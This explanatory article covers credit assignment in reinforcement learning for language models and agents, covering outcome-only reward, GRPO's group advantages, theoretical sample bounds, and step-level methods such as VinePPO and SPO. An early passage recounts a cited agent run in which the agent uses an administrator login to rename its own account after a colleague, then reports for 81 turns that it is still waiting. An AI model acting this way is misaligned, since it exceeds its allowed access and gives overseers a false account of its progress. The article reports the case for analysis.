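# Credit assignment to intermediate reasoning steps compared with outcome-only reinforcement learning

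## Reward, deliberation and the question of what to credit

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by reward. The program attempts a task, a person or another program scores the result, and training makes the choices that led to good scores more likely and those that led to bad scores less likely. Developers use it to train language models that reason in writing before they answer, and agents, which are models that call tools, read the results and continue for many turns. A long attempt contains many choices but often receives a single score. Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each choice contributed to that score.

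*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a failed run by an agent in a simulated software company. The agent's task was to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent had an administrator's login to the company chat and used it to rename its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting, and it never copied the repository.

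Wang and colleagues trace the fault to one deliberation step (one unit of thinking before an action), in which the agent chose to rename an account when it could have searched the staff directory. Whether training should also discourage the waiting is harder to judge. A sensible agent waits after asking a colleague a question, so "wait less" would be a bad lesson for most tasks. But two observations during the run showed evidence of the mistake, and the agent acted on neither. If training spread the blame evenly over the run's 98 actions, the waiting would receive more than four fifths of it and the decision to rename about one hundredth.

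There is also more than one thing that "the step to blame" can mean. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs and looked in each for the first error, the earliest wrong step that led to the failure. The median first error came 18% of the way through the run. For 88 of the runs, people had already labelled a decisive step, defined as the step whose correction would have avoided the failure. In 37 of those 88 the first error came before the decisive step. The two labels answer different questions, so both can be right. (The exact figures deserve some caution. An AI model, Claude, located the first errors, with one reading per run, and it rated its own confidence as high for only 38 of the 95.)

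### Policy, reward and advantage

*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret et al., 2023) describes an agent that takes actions in an environment. The agent may observe part of the environment before each action and may receive a number, called the reward, afterwards. The agent's policy gives each available action a probability in every situation, or state. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, from the prompt to the final result. Training adjusts the policy so that its rollouts earn more reward on average.

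The value of a partial rollout is the expected final reward if the agent continues from that point. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the value is the probability of success. The advantage of a choice is how much higher the expected final reward is after that choice than after the average choice from the same point.

A toy problem from Pignatelli and colleagues shows that an action can be followed by reward and still have zero advantage. An agent chooses between two actions at every state, but the first choice alone determines whether it reaches the square with a reward of 1. If the agent chooses at random, the value is ½ before the first choice and 1 after a good one, so a good first choice has an advantage of +½. Every later choice has an advantage of zero because it can't change the result. A method that uses only the final reward still gives the later choices in a successful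 rollout as much credit as the first.

Training turns these numbers into changes in the policy through the policy gradient, a method to which Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, gave a general theoretical footing in 1999:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

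Here θ stands for the network's adjustable parameters, and J(θ) is the average reward the policy earns with them. The symbol ∇_θ means the direction of change in θ that increases the quantity after it fastest. 𝔼 is an average over rollouts from the current policy, and t counts the actions in a rollout. The state at action t is s_t, the action taken there is a_t, and π is the probability the policy gave that action in that state. A_t is the weight on the action. A positive weight makes the action more likely next time, a negative weight makes it less likely, and a weight of zero has no effect. Nearly every method of credit assignment is a way of choosing this weight.

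The crudest proposal is to use the final reward itself as the weight. When rewards are 0 or 1, this wastes information, because every failure gets a weight of zero and contributes nothing to training. Trainers therefore subtract a baseline, roughly the reward they would expect on that task. If an agent succeeds on three attempts in ten, the baseline is 0.3, so a success gets a weight of +0.7 and a failure gets −0.3. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which DeepSeek used for its R1 reasoning model, uses the average reward from several rollouts on the same task as the baseline.

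Subtracting a baseline leaves the average direction of training unchanged, provided the baseline does not depend on the action. The reason is short. In any state the probabilities of all the actions add up to 1, and a constant has no gradient:

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

A well-chosen baseline therefore reduces noise without adding bias. But as Zhang (2026) points out in the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic*, it doesn't distinguish between the actions in a rollout. All 98 actions in the Alex Turner run would still get the same −0.3.

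### Each written token is an action

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (Manvi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to frame this as a reinforcement learning problem. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and the action is the next token. The environment only appends that token to the text, and the model receives a single reward at the end.

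Reasoning models write a chain of thought before the answer. Outcome-only reinforcement learning treats the tokens in the chain of thought the same way as the tokens in the answer. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token, and the terms for "suppose n is even" have the same form as the terms for the final number. When the answer is right, training raises the probability of both the chain of thought and the answer.

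Uniform credit rewards every step of a successful rollout equally, including any mistakes. Manvi and colleagues give the example of a rollout in which the model makes a mistake, notices it and goes on to the correct answer. A good estimate of value would fall at the mistake and rise again at the correction, so the mistake would get a negative weight even though the rollout succeeded.

For agents, credit can be assigned to whole turns or to individual tokens. Zhang treats an agent's complete response in one turn as a single action, so the problem becomes finding first which turn mattered and then which tokens within it did.

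### Minsky's question

The credit assignment problem is much older than language models. Marvin Minsky stated it in 1961, when the hard tasks were chess and checkers. A game has a clear result, but "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions" (quoted in Pignatelli et al.), and the problem is how to divide credit for the success among those decisions.

Minsky considered a task with a million decisions and asked whether each could be given a millionth of the credit. He answered that this works only in special cases, where the decisions are nearly independent of one another, and that machines built this way are correspondingly weak at solving problems.

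R. M. Friedberg had built a system that generated programs of 64 instructions for a very simple simulated computer. Whenever a whole program worked, the system reinforced the individual instructions in it. It learned a few trivial tasks, but took about a thousand times longer than blind chance would have. Minsky attributed the failure to credit assignment. He argued that an instruction is useful only in combination with others, so credit belongs to groups of instructions that do a job together, such as subroutines. His remedy, adopted from Allen Newell, was to break the task into goals and reinforce the subgoals that led to a goal's success.

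Today that reads as an argument for step-level credit, meaning a reward or penalty that differs between the steps of one rollout. But it is too pessimistic about outcome-only reward, since language models have learned a great deal of mathematics from rewards on the final answer alone. The starting point probably explains much of the difference, because Friedberg's system began with random instructions, while a pretrained model begins with working that is often sensible. Minsky's observation about context still holds, though. A line of reasoning that is harmless in one proof can ruin another, so each step has to be judged within the proof where it appears.

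The 1961 formulation of the credit assignment problem also left open how to measure credit. In their survey, Pignatelli and colleagues collect six later restatements of the problem and find that they agree informally but use different mathematical measures. They decline to name one measure as the right one.

### Where the reward lands

What the reward depends on and which tokens it affects are separate questions, though people often confuse them. Separating them gives three training schemes, which differ only in their policy-gradient weights.

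| Scheme | Weight on the written thoughts | Weight on the final action |
|---|---|---|
| Reward on the final action alone | zero | reward minus baseline |
| Outcome-only reward on the whole rollout | reward minus baseline | reward minus baseline |
| Step-level credit | a separate number for each step | its own number |

The first scheme treats the thoughts as fixed context. Training directly adjusts which answer the model gives after its reasoning, but not the reasoning itself, though the thoughts may still drift because the same network writes both. In the Alex Turner run, the penalty would fall on the last message about waiting, and the renaming would go unpenalized.

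"Outcome-only reward" here means the second scheme. The name misleads people, because outcome-only training also trains the reasoning. The reward depends only on the final result, but it applies equally to everything in the rollout, including the thoughts. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes this uniform treatment as standard practice in current training on checkable answers, and criticizes it for ignoring which steps contributed to success or failure.

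Step-level credit could put most of the blame on the decision to rename the account and little or none on the good steps before it. Final results can be enough to assign credit this way. Manvi and colleagues train their value estimator only on rollouts and their final rewards, and still get a different weight for each token. Step-level credit can also use extra information. For example, some developers use human marks to train process reward models, which grade individual reasoning steps.

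More detailed credit is not always better. A uniform penalty on a failed rollout also penalises its sound steps, but successful rollouts containing the same steps tend to offset this. If a step-level grader wrongly scores a sound step as bad, it penalises that step every time, and more data will not correct the error. Replacing uniform credit with step-level grades therefore reduces noise but risks systematic error, and whether the change helps depends on how accurate the grades are.

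### Considerations that never reach the page

A consideration is a fact, plan or reason that bears on the choice and forms the content of a deliberation step. Some considerations appear as text, while others exist only as patterns of activity inside the network as it computes the next token. Training affects these two kinds through different mechanisms.

Pignatelli and colleagues distinguish temporal credit assignment, which divides an outcome among successive decisions, from structural credit assignment, which divides it among the parameters of a neural network. A written consideration is a sequence of tokens, each sampled from the policy, so temporal credit assignment applies to it directly. A trainer can read it, delete it, restart generation from just before it, or penalize it.

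A consideration that the model doesn't write down has no term of its own in the policy gradient, because the policy never chose it as an action. Training changes it only through the gradient of the tokens that the model did write. Backpropagation computes that gradient by working backwards through the network's layers to find how each parameter affected the probability of each token. If an internal pattern made a token more likely and that token has a negative weight in the policy gradient, the update tends to weaken the pattern.

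This limits what a penalty on a written thought can achieve. If training penalises the agent for writing that it could rename an account to match the colleague's name, the agent will write that less often. It could still form the plan without writing it down and carry it out, unless training also penalises the action. Minsky later used the word "censor" for a learned mechanism that blocks a line of thought before it forms. A penalty on text might produce a similar mechanism, or it might only change what the agent writes.

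### How long the rollouts are

Minsky's million decisions were hypothetical, but the typical sizes Zhang gives for tasks that researchers now use to train and test language models range up to a million tokens.

| Task | Turns | Tokens | Decision points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school word problems (GSM8K) | 1 | 200–800 | 3–10 steps |
| Harder mathematics problems (MATH) | 1 | 1,000–5,000 | 5–20 steps |
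| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 1 | 10,000–30,000 or more | 20–100 steps |
| Tasks on websites (WebArena) | 10–30 | 30,000–100,000 | 10–30 turns |
| Repairs to real software (SWE-bench) | 20–100 or more | 100,000–500,000 or more | 20–100 turns or more |
| Operating a desktop computer (OSWorld) | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 | 50–100 turns or more |

Token counts somewhat overstate the difficulty, because most tokens in a sentence follow almost automatically from the ones before. The last column is closer to the number of real choices, which grows far more slowly. A desktop task may use a thousand times as many tokens as a school word problem but have perhaps ten times as many points at which the agent could have chosen differently.

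Zhang is not fully consistent about how much longer rollouts weaken the learning signal. Zhang first estimates that with 100 turns and a pass-or-fail reward, the signal-to-noise ratio per action is roughly a hundred times lower than in a single turn. Zhang later says there is no universal multiplier of this kind, since the noise also depends on the baseline, the mix of rollouts and how the separate actions' effects on the network correlate. The later statement is safer to rely on. Uniform credit does get less informative as rollouts grow, but length alone doesn't determine by how much.

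Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) reports the same difficulty in training a commercial coding model. It says that rollouts can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens and that the final reward is a noisy signal of where something went wrong. Its example is a model that calls a nonexistent tool, gets an error message and carries on with valid calls. Among hundreds of calls, one such error barely changes the final reward. If the task succeeds anyway, an outcome-only reward makes the bad call slightly more likely.

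## What an outcome-only reward does to the steps before the answer

An outcome-only reward can reinforce a bad tool call when the rollout succeeds, as in Cursor's example. But training averages over many rollouts, and a harmful step leads to failure more often than its alternatives do. Given enough rollouts, an outcome-only reward can therefore discourage a bad step without grading it, though it is hard to know how many rollouts are enough.

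### One GRPO update

GRPO samples a group of G rollouts on the same question. A checker gives each one a reward, usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The estimated advantage of rollout i is

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

where R_i is its reward and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. As *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains, every token in the rollout gets this same number.

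Suppose a model attempts a question eight times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each success has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each failure has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The update raises the probability of every token in the two successes and lowers the probability of every token in the six failures.

*PrAg-PO* (2026) writes out the full objective, which also limits how far the policy can move. Trainers often make several small updates from one batch of rollouts, so for each token they track the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the model wrote it. Once that ratio has moved more than a set fraction in the direction the advantage favours, the token's reward term stops contributing to the update. With a limit of 20%, a success can push a token's probability from 0.50 to about 0.60 before this happens. Another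 term penalises drift from a reference model, but neither limit distinguishes good steps from bad ones.

How much each token counts also depends on how the loss is averaged. The original GRPO averaged over the tokens within each rollout first, so a token in a 10,000-token rollout counted a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token rollout. Most training libraries now average over all the tokens in the group, which gives every token equal weight but gives longer rollouts more weight in total.

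Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to questions the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). In large groups, a question with a 5% success rate gets about 2.3 times the multiplier of one with a 50% success rate. Zhou, Ye and colleagues report in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) that Davis and Recht proved GRPO maximises an arcsine transformation of the average reward instead of the average reward itself. Zhang gives a version without the division, which is easier to work through by hand because the advantage is just the reward minus the group average.

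### How a first step earns credit

Take a problem with two possible approaches, X and Y. The model picks between them with equal chance in its first step. X succeeds 75% of the time and Y 25%, so the average reward is 0.5, and that is the baseline. A rollout that starts with X gets a credit of +0.5 if it succeeds and −0.5 if it fails. On average X gets

$$0.75 \times 0.5 + 0.25 \times (-0.5) = +0.25$$

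The true advantage of X is 0.75 − 0.5, which is also 0.25. Y gets −0.25 on average. Training therefore shifts the model towards X, even though the reward depends only on the final answer.

This works for later steps as well. For any choice a in state s, with baseline b, the average credit is

$$\mathbb{E}[R - b \mid s, a] = A(s,a) + \big(V(s) - b\big)$$

Here A is the true advantage of the choice and V is the value of the partial rollout before it. The bracket is the same for every choice in that state, so it acts as a baseline and has no effect on the average update. For example, after choosing X the model might write "Let us simplify" or "Simplifying". Both phrases get +0.25 on average because X was a good start. But since the probabilities must sum to one, these equal contributions cancel, and neither phrase becomes more likely on average.

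(GRPO's baseline has a small flaw here, since the group average includes the rollout's own reward. Without the division by the standard deviation, this shrinks the average update by a factor of (G−1)/G, or one eighth for a group of eight. The direction stays the same.)

So uniform credit is right on average, but it is noisy. X's average credit is 0.25, but each rollout that includes X gives it either +0.5 or −0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.43. After 12 samples of X, the standard error is 0.43/√12, or about 0.125, which puts the average two standard errors above zero. The model picks X half the time, so getting 12 samples takes about 24 rollouts. A group of eight rollouts contains only about four samples of X, and with four samples, X's average credit is zero or below about a quarter of the time.

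Suppose the model sometimes remarks that the problem is interesting, and that the remark has nothing to do with success. The remark gets +0.5 half the time and −0.5 half the time, which averages to zero, but over 12 rollouts its average credit will still be at least 0.25 away from zero about 15% of the time. A long chain of thought can contain hundreds of irrelevant remarks, so some will look as useful as X or as harmful as Y. Using more rollouts shrinks these errors, and restarting the model from the middle of a rollout can separate X's share of the credit from that of later steps.

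If the trainer applied the reward to the final action alone, the choice of X would get no direct update. The model might get better at finishing both approaches and still start with Y half the time. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) point out in *RREDCoT* that a chain of thought affects the reward only indirectly, by changing the probabilities of the possible answers. In this example, that indirect effect is 50 percentage points.

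Some experiments also suggest that outcome rewards can improve how models handle steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies verifiers, which are models that judge solutions. A DeepSeek-distilled verifier trained on outcomes got better at judging both whole solutions and individual steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also improved quickly at judging whole solutions, but its step checking got worse later in training. The paper attributes the difference to the DeepSeek-distilled model being better at checking steps at the start of training. These results are for models that check solutions, and models that write them might behave differently.

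### Groups in which every rollout has the same result

If all eight rollouts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the group average, so every advantage is 0. The reward then produces no update, however good or bad the individual steps were.

Zhou and colleagues show that the GRPO gradient is a U-statistic, a type of average over sets of samples. Without the division by the standard deviation, the gradient is (up to a constant factor) the average of the following quantity over all pairs of rollouts:

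$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(R_i - R_j)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_j)\big)$$

where y_i is the text of rollout i. Two rollouts with equal rewards contribute zero. A success and a failure together push the model towards the text of the success and away from the text of the failure, and any opening words they share cancel out. GRPO therefore learns only from contrasts between results. Unfortunately two long rollouts rarely share more than a short opening, so most of the irrelevant text in each stays in the comparison.

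If each rollout succeeds with probability p, the chance of a same-result group is p^G + (1−p)^G.

| Success rate per rollout | Same-result groups, 8 rollouts | Same-result groups, 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | almost none |
| 10% | 43% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 66% | 4% |
| 1% | 92% | 53% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 94% |

This is a serious problem on hard questions. In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) found that more than 80% of groups contained no success at the start of training on a set of Olympiad-level problems. Such groups provide no learning signal for outcome-only training. When they used Gemini 2.5 Pro to locate the first errors in failed rollouts, more than 60% of those errors came after the 50th step, so much of the work in these rollouts may still have been sound.

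Larger groups help. DeepSeek used 64 rollouts per question to train DeepSeekMath, the model it introduced GRPO with. Zhou and colleagues prove that as groups grow, GRPO approaches the performance of an ideal algorithm that already knows the policy's value. But even with a perfect baseline for the question, every token in a rollout still gets the same weight.

Excluding same-result groups also distorts the credit in the groups that remain. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, show that advantages estimated from mixed groups are on average too low on hard questions and too high on easy ones, with no average error at a success rate of exactly 50%. With a success rate of 10% and groups of eight, the average success rate in mixed groups is 17.6%, because every mixed group has at least one success. By their formulas, a right answer then gets an average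 advantage of +0.79 instead of the true +0.90, and a wrong answer gets −0.17 instead of −0.10. They correct for this by reweighting questions by difficulty, and report better results on five mathematics benchmarks.

The paper's title overstates the problem. The average error is zero across all groups, including those with no update, as the paper says. In a group with both right and wrong answers, right answers always get a positive weight and wrong answers a negative one. The error changes how much each question counts relative to the others, but not which steps are reinforced on a given question.

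### Considerations that the model never writes down

Perhaps the model chose X because it detected a symmetry in the problem that it did not mention in its text. Backpropagation uses the chain rule to assign credit to the computation that detected the symmetry.

Let h be the strength of the symmetry pattern inside the network and w the weight with which it favours writing X. In the simplest case the log-odds of writing X are wh plus other influences, and the derivatives are

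$$\frac{\partial \log \pi(X)}{\partial w} = (1-\pi(X))\,h, \qquad \frac{\partial \log \pi(X)}{\partial h} = (1-\pi(X))\,w$$

The trainer multiplies both by the credit for X. If the rollout succeeds, the credit is +0.5. With π(X) = 0.5 and h = 1, w then increases by 0.25 times the learning rate, so the same pattern will make X more likely next time. Backpropagation passes the other derivative to earlier layers. They change to strengthen the pattern on similar problems if w is positive, and to weaken it if w is negative, because a negative w means the pattern made X less likely.

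The model samples the words of its written steps, so some rollouts from the same point contain a given step and others don't, and comparing their results shows whether the step helped. Patterns inside the network normally aren't sampled. The same text produces the same pattern, so no rollout shows what would have happened without it. The derivative measures only how a small change in the pattern would have altered the probability of the words the model wrote. A pattern that happened to be active in a successful rollout can therefore get credit even if it didn't help, and it loses that credit only if training includes other problems where the pattern is active and the rollout fails.

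A pattern can also receive credit from much later in the text. The network uses its internal activity at earlier positions when it writes an answer, so the derivative for the answer flows back to those positions. This happens even if the trainer applies the reward only to the final action.

### How many more rollouts outcome labels need

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) makes the best-known theoretical case that outcome supervision is not much harder than step supervision. In its setting, each step has a reward and the outcome is the sum of these rewards. One learner gets the reward for every step in a fixed set of recorded rollouts, while the other gets only each rollout's total.

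The second learner can estimate what is missing. It fits a function that gives each step a reward, choosing the function whose sums best match the recorded totals. It then fills in the step rewards and runs any method designed for step labels. Up to a constant, the resulting error in a policy's estimated average reward is at most

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where H is the number of steps, n is the number of rollouts, |ℛ| is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often the policy under study takes some action in some state and how often the recorded data contain it. The error grows as a power of H, so long tasks cost more, but the cost does not grow exponentially.

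If rollouts didn't share states, the fitted function could give step 3 the credit that step 7 earned and still get every total right. But many rollouts pass through the same states, which limits the errors the function can make. Suppose several routes lead into a state and several lead out. If the function overrates one route in by 0.3, it has to underrate every route out by 0.3 to match the totals. It must then overrate every other route in by 0.3 too, so the error can't make one route in look better than another.

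The coverage assumption also looks mild at first, because Jia and colleagues need good coverage only of single actions, not of whole sequences. If the recorded data come from random choices between two actions at each of 20 steps, each action makes up half the choices in its state, so C is at most 2. Any particular sequence of 20 actions appears only about once in a million rollouts.

For language models, though, the state is the whole text so far. Two rollouts that differ in one early word therefore never reach the same state again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when they apply their result to another training method, direct preference optimisation. At the level of tokens, their coverage condition essentially becomes coverage of whole rollouts. A network may treat two differently worded proofs of the same lemma as nearly the same state, which would help, but the theorem doesn't establish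 that. The theorem also applies only to recorded data, whereas GRPO generates new rollouts as the policy changes.

Where the theorem applies, it shows that outcome labels can contain enough information to recover the step rewards. The method that recovers them gives each step its own credit, whereas GRPO gives every step the same credit, so the theorem does not show that uniform credit is good enough. The result is an argument against paying people to label steps, and it is compatible with step-level credit. Jia and colleagues suggest that any gap seen in practice probably comes from the algorithms.

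In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) proved that coming within ε of the best policy over H steps takes on the order of H⁴/ε² rollouts with outcome labels, compared with H³/ε² with step labels. For 20 steps, that means roughly 20 times as many rollouts. Their worst case is a simple chain with two actions per step and no randomness in the environment, so the extra rollouts are needed entirely because H rewards are compressed into one number.

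All of this assumes that the outcome is a sum, but in a proof, one wrong step can ruin the result. Ren and Xie show that if the outcome is 1 only when all H steps succeed, any method may need about 2^H rollouts, or about a million for 20 steps, even with good coverage of single actions. The cause is the same as with same-result groups. When each step has even odds of success, nearly every recorded rollout fails, and the failures look alike. A pretrained model usually has much better odds. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, calculates that a 100-step process in which each step is 99% reliable gets every step right 37% of the time. The exponential number of rollouts is therefore a problem mainly on tasks far beyond the model's current ability.

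Outcome-only rewards can require far more data even when tasks are short. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) studied learners that collect their own data. With good coverage, learning from outcome rewards again takes only about H times as many rollouts as learning from step rewards. But they also constructed two-step tasks in which the number of rollouts needed with outcome rewards grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in the reward function. With step rewards, it grows only as the square of that number.

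### Does noise grow with the number of turns?

Zhang estimates that 100 turns make the signal-to-noise ratio per action about 100 times worse. The reasoning is that every turn gets the same noisy weight, so the total variance of the gradient grows in proportion to the number of turns. We can test this on the X/Y example.

Adding 99 irrelevant turns after the choice between X and Y does not make X's own credit noisier. The credit is still +0.5 or −0.5 with an average of 0.25, and after 12 samples of X that average is still two standard errors above zero. But the extra turns do add noise to the network's parameters, which all the turns share. If the 100 turns give independent random pushes of equal size, the variance is 100 times that of one turn, so the noise is typically √100 = 10 times as large.

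The signal-to-noise ratio gets 100 times worse if all the signal comes from one turn, every turn affects the same parameters, and noise is measured by its variance. If noise is measured by its standard deviation, the ratio gets only 10 times worse. Either way, restoring it takes about 100 times as many rollouts. The loss is smaller if the turns affect different parameters, and it can be larger if their noise is correlated.

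Longer tasks may also make each decision matter less. A turn that raises the chance of success from 50% to 55% has an advantage of 0.05, but its credit in each sample is still either +0.5 or −0.5. It takes about 400 samples for its average credit to be two standard errors above zero, compared with 12 for X. Agents also face noise from their environment. Ielanskyi and colleagues note that in plain text generation, all the randomness comes from the model's own choices. An agent's rollout can fail because a website doesn't load, whatever the agent chose.

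Emadi makes the stronger claim that the signal from early steps decays exponentially with the number of steps that follow. The proof assumes that each later step shrinks the difference between good and bad earlier work by at least a fixed factor. In Emadi's example of a 50-stage semiconductor line, each stage keeps at most 85% of the signal. Final tests on 10,000 wafers can then trace effects across about 47 stages. By the same formula, doubling the number of wafers adds only about four stages. Emadi argues that the theorem of Jia and colleagues does not cover this setting, because coverage worsens exponentially with the length of the process.

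Whether this applies to reasoning depends on whether later steps blur the effects of earlier ones. If a model can usually recover from a bad start, the start has little effect on the final reward, so the signal is weak. Failing to learn about one such step does little harm, though the losses can add up over many. If an early mistake cannot be repaired, such as a false lemma on which the whole proof relies, its effect carries through to the final reward and the signal persists. Uniform credit has the most trouble with long tasks in which many small decisions each shift the chance of success by a few percentage points.

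## Measuring a step's contribution by running again from it

A language model can resume from any point in its own text, so a trainer can measure a step's contribution by running the model several times from just before the step and several times from just after it. If the model succeeds in 50% of the runs from before the step and 55% of the runs from after it, the step raised the chance of success by five percentage points. Each run takes computing time, so the trainer has to choose which stretches of text to measure.

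### Tokens, segments, thoughts and turns

The smallest possible step is a single token. Assigning credit to every token would miss nothing, but a 1,000-token solution would need runs from 1,000 places, and most of those runs would add no information. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) found that even whole steps usually barely change the chance of success. They split solutions into steps at line breaks and punctuation, and divide long steps at an equals sign. A line is easy for a person to read and judge, but it may contain several decisions or none.

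*Segment Policy Optimization* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) splits the model's output into segments based on where the model is unsure. It marks every token to which the model gave a probability below 0.9 and ends a segment after every fifth marked token, even mid-sentence. Many marked tokens are at points where the model makes a mistake. In a word problem about selling trees, the model wrote 600 × $300 when it needed 24 × $300, and it was unsure at the digit 6. Ending a segment after every second marked token worked slightly better than after every fifth, and ending one after every hundredth worked much worse. So on these grade-school problems, there was little to gain from shortening segments to single tokens.

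In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, the model sets the boundaries between its reasoning steps. The trainer asks for one step at a time, up to 20, each ending with a closing marker. Each step is then a complete thought that the model can later refer to by number. This works only if the model reasons in that format, whereas cutting at tokens the model is unsure of works on any text.

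For agents, the natural step to measure is the turn, because each turn ends in an action that the environment responds to. A turn can still contain several decisions, and restarting from a turn requires restoring the environment as well as the text.

### Credit as a change in value

Kazemnejad and Guo both give a step credit equal to the change in value across it. If s_k is the text before step k, the credit is

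$$c_k = V(s_{k+1}) - V(s_k)$$

This is the advantage of the step, because the value before it already averages over everything the model might have written there. When we add up the credits in a rollout of K steps, the values in the middle cancel:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} c_k = V(s_{K+1}) - V(s_1) = R - V(s_1)$$

The value after the last step is the final reward R, and the value before the first step is the baseline. Uniform credit gives every step the full R minus the baseline, while with this method the steps' credits add up to that amount.

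In the X/Y problem, the value starts at 0.5. It rises to 0.75 if the model chooses X and falls to 0.25 if it chooses Y.

| Rollout | Credit for the first choice | Credit for the later steps | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, then success | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.5 |
| X, then failure | +0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 |
| Y, then success | −0.25 | +0.75 | +0.5 |
| Y, then failure | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.5 |

X gets +0.25 even when the rollout fails, because choosing X was a good decision. The later steps together get −0.75, which the trainer can divide further by measuring the value at more points.

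These figures use exact values, but a trainer has only estimates. With nine runs from each point, the standard error of X's credit is about 0.22, which is half the noise of uniform credit but takes 18 extra runs. For a first choice, 18 ordinary rollouts would be more useful. About nine of them would start with X, and their average credit would have a standard error of only 0.14. Restarting is worthwhile later in a rollout, at points that fresh rollouts will almost never reach again.

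This credit measures how useful a step was to the current model, not whether it was correct. Kazemnejad and colleagues give an example where the two agree. Given f(x) = 2x − 3 and g(f(x)) = 5 − 4x, the model had to find g(4). It set out to find f(4), but it needed the x for which f(x) = 4. That step got −0.6, and every later step got zero because the attempt was already bound to fail. In another example, the model was writing a sum as a single fraction. One line got −0.3 and the next got +0.4, though neither contained a mistake or an insight. If those estimates came from the usual nine runs, chance could explain swings of that size.

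A step's credit also depends on the order of the steps. If either of two observations would have been enough to solve a problem, the first gets all the credit and the second gets none. Zhang describes SCAR, a method that avoids this by averaging a segment's contribution over different orderings. Calculating the average exactly for n segments requires results for 2ⁿ combinations, so SCAR samples some of them.

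### VinePPO: nine continuations from every step

VinePPO estimates these value changes directly. For each training rollout, it works as follows:

1. Split the rollout into steps.
2. At the start of each step, feed the text so far back to the current model and sample nine continuations.
3. Average their rewards to estimate the value at that point.
4. Give every token in the step the next value minus this one.

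The continuations are used only to estimate values, and the model does not train on them. The rest of the procedure is PPO, an older training method that normally predicts the values with a second network.

(Zhang's survey gives VinePPO's credit as the final reward minus the value before the step. That is a different quantity. In a rollout that chose X and then failed, it would give X −0.5.)

Solutions to competition problems average about eight steps, so each training rollout needs roughly 72 continuations, although the later ones are short. An update took 380 seconds with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, compared with 80 for PPO. With a 7-billion-parameter model on faster hardware, it took 583 seconds, compared with 312 for PPO.

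Each update achieved more, however. On the MATH benchmark, the small model matched PPO's best accuracy in a ninth of the updates and a third of the time. The larger one needed about a third of the updates and two thirds of the time. (The small model's figures don't quite fit together. A ninth of the updates at 4.75 times the duration comes to about half the time, not a third.)

VinePPO also reached higher test accuracy than PPO and GRPO on both MATH and GSM8K. Every method had 64 training rollouts per question, but that count excludes the continuations VinePPO generates. GRPO could have trained on many more rollouts if it had generated as much text as VinePPO, and the detailed timings compare VinePPO only with PPO. The experiment therefore supports the value of accurate credit more strongly than it supports using compute for continuations instead of more rollouts.

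Accuracy rose as Kazemnejad and colleagues went from one to three to nine continuations per step, and nine also gave the fastest progress in wall-clock time. With nine, 70–90% of the estimates were within 0.05 of averages over 256 continuations. Nine can be this accurate because many points in a solution have a chance of success near 0 or 1, where the continuations nearly always agree. When the chance of success is 50%, an estimate from nine continuations has a standard error of 0.17.

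### SPO: fewer restarts, and trees for long solutions

For short solutions, SPO also samples nine continuations from each boundary, but it has fewer boundaries than VinePPO. It then applies a segment's credit only to the unsure tokens in it, on the reasoning that a token the model was almost certain to write did little to change the value. This mask needs no extra runs, and it can be added to GRPO. Guo and colleagues tested both methods with and without it on GSM8K, using the same 1.1-billion-parameter model as Kazemnejad and colleagues:

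| Method | Credit to every token | Credit to unsure tokens only |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.7% | 53.6% |
| SPO | 55.0% | 56.7% |

Segment-level credit adds 9.3 points without the mask but only 3.1 with it. The mask alone therefore closes most of the 11-point gap between plain GRPO and full SPO, without running anything again. It is probably worth trying before step-level credit.

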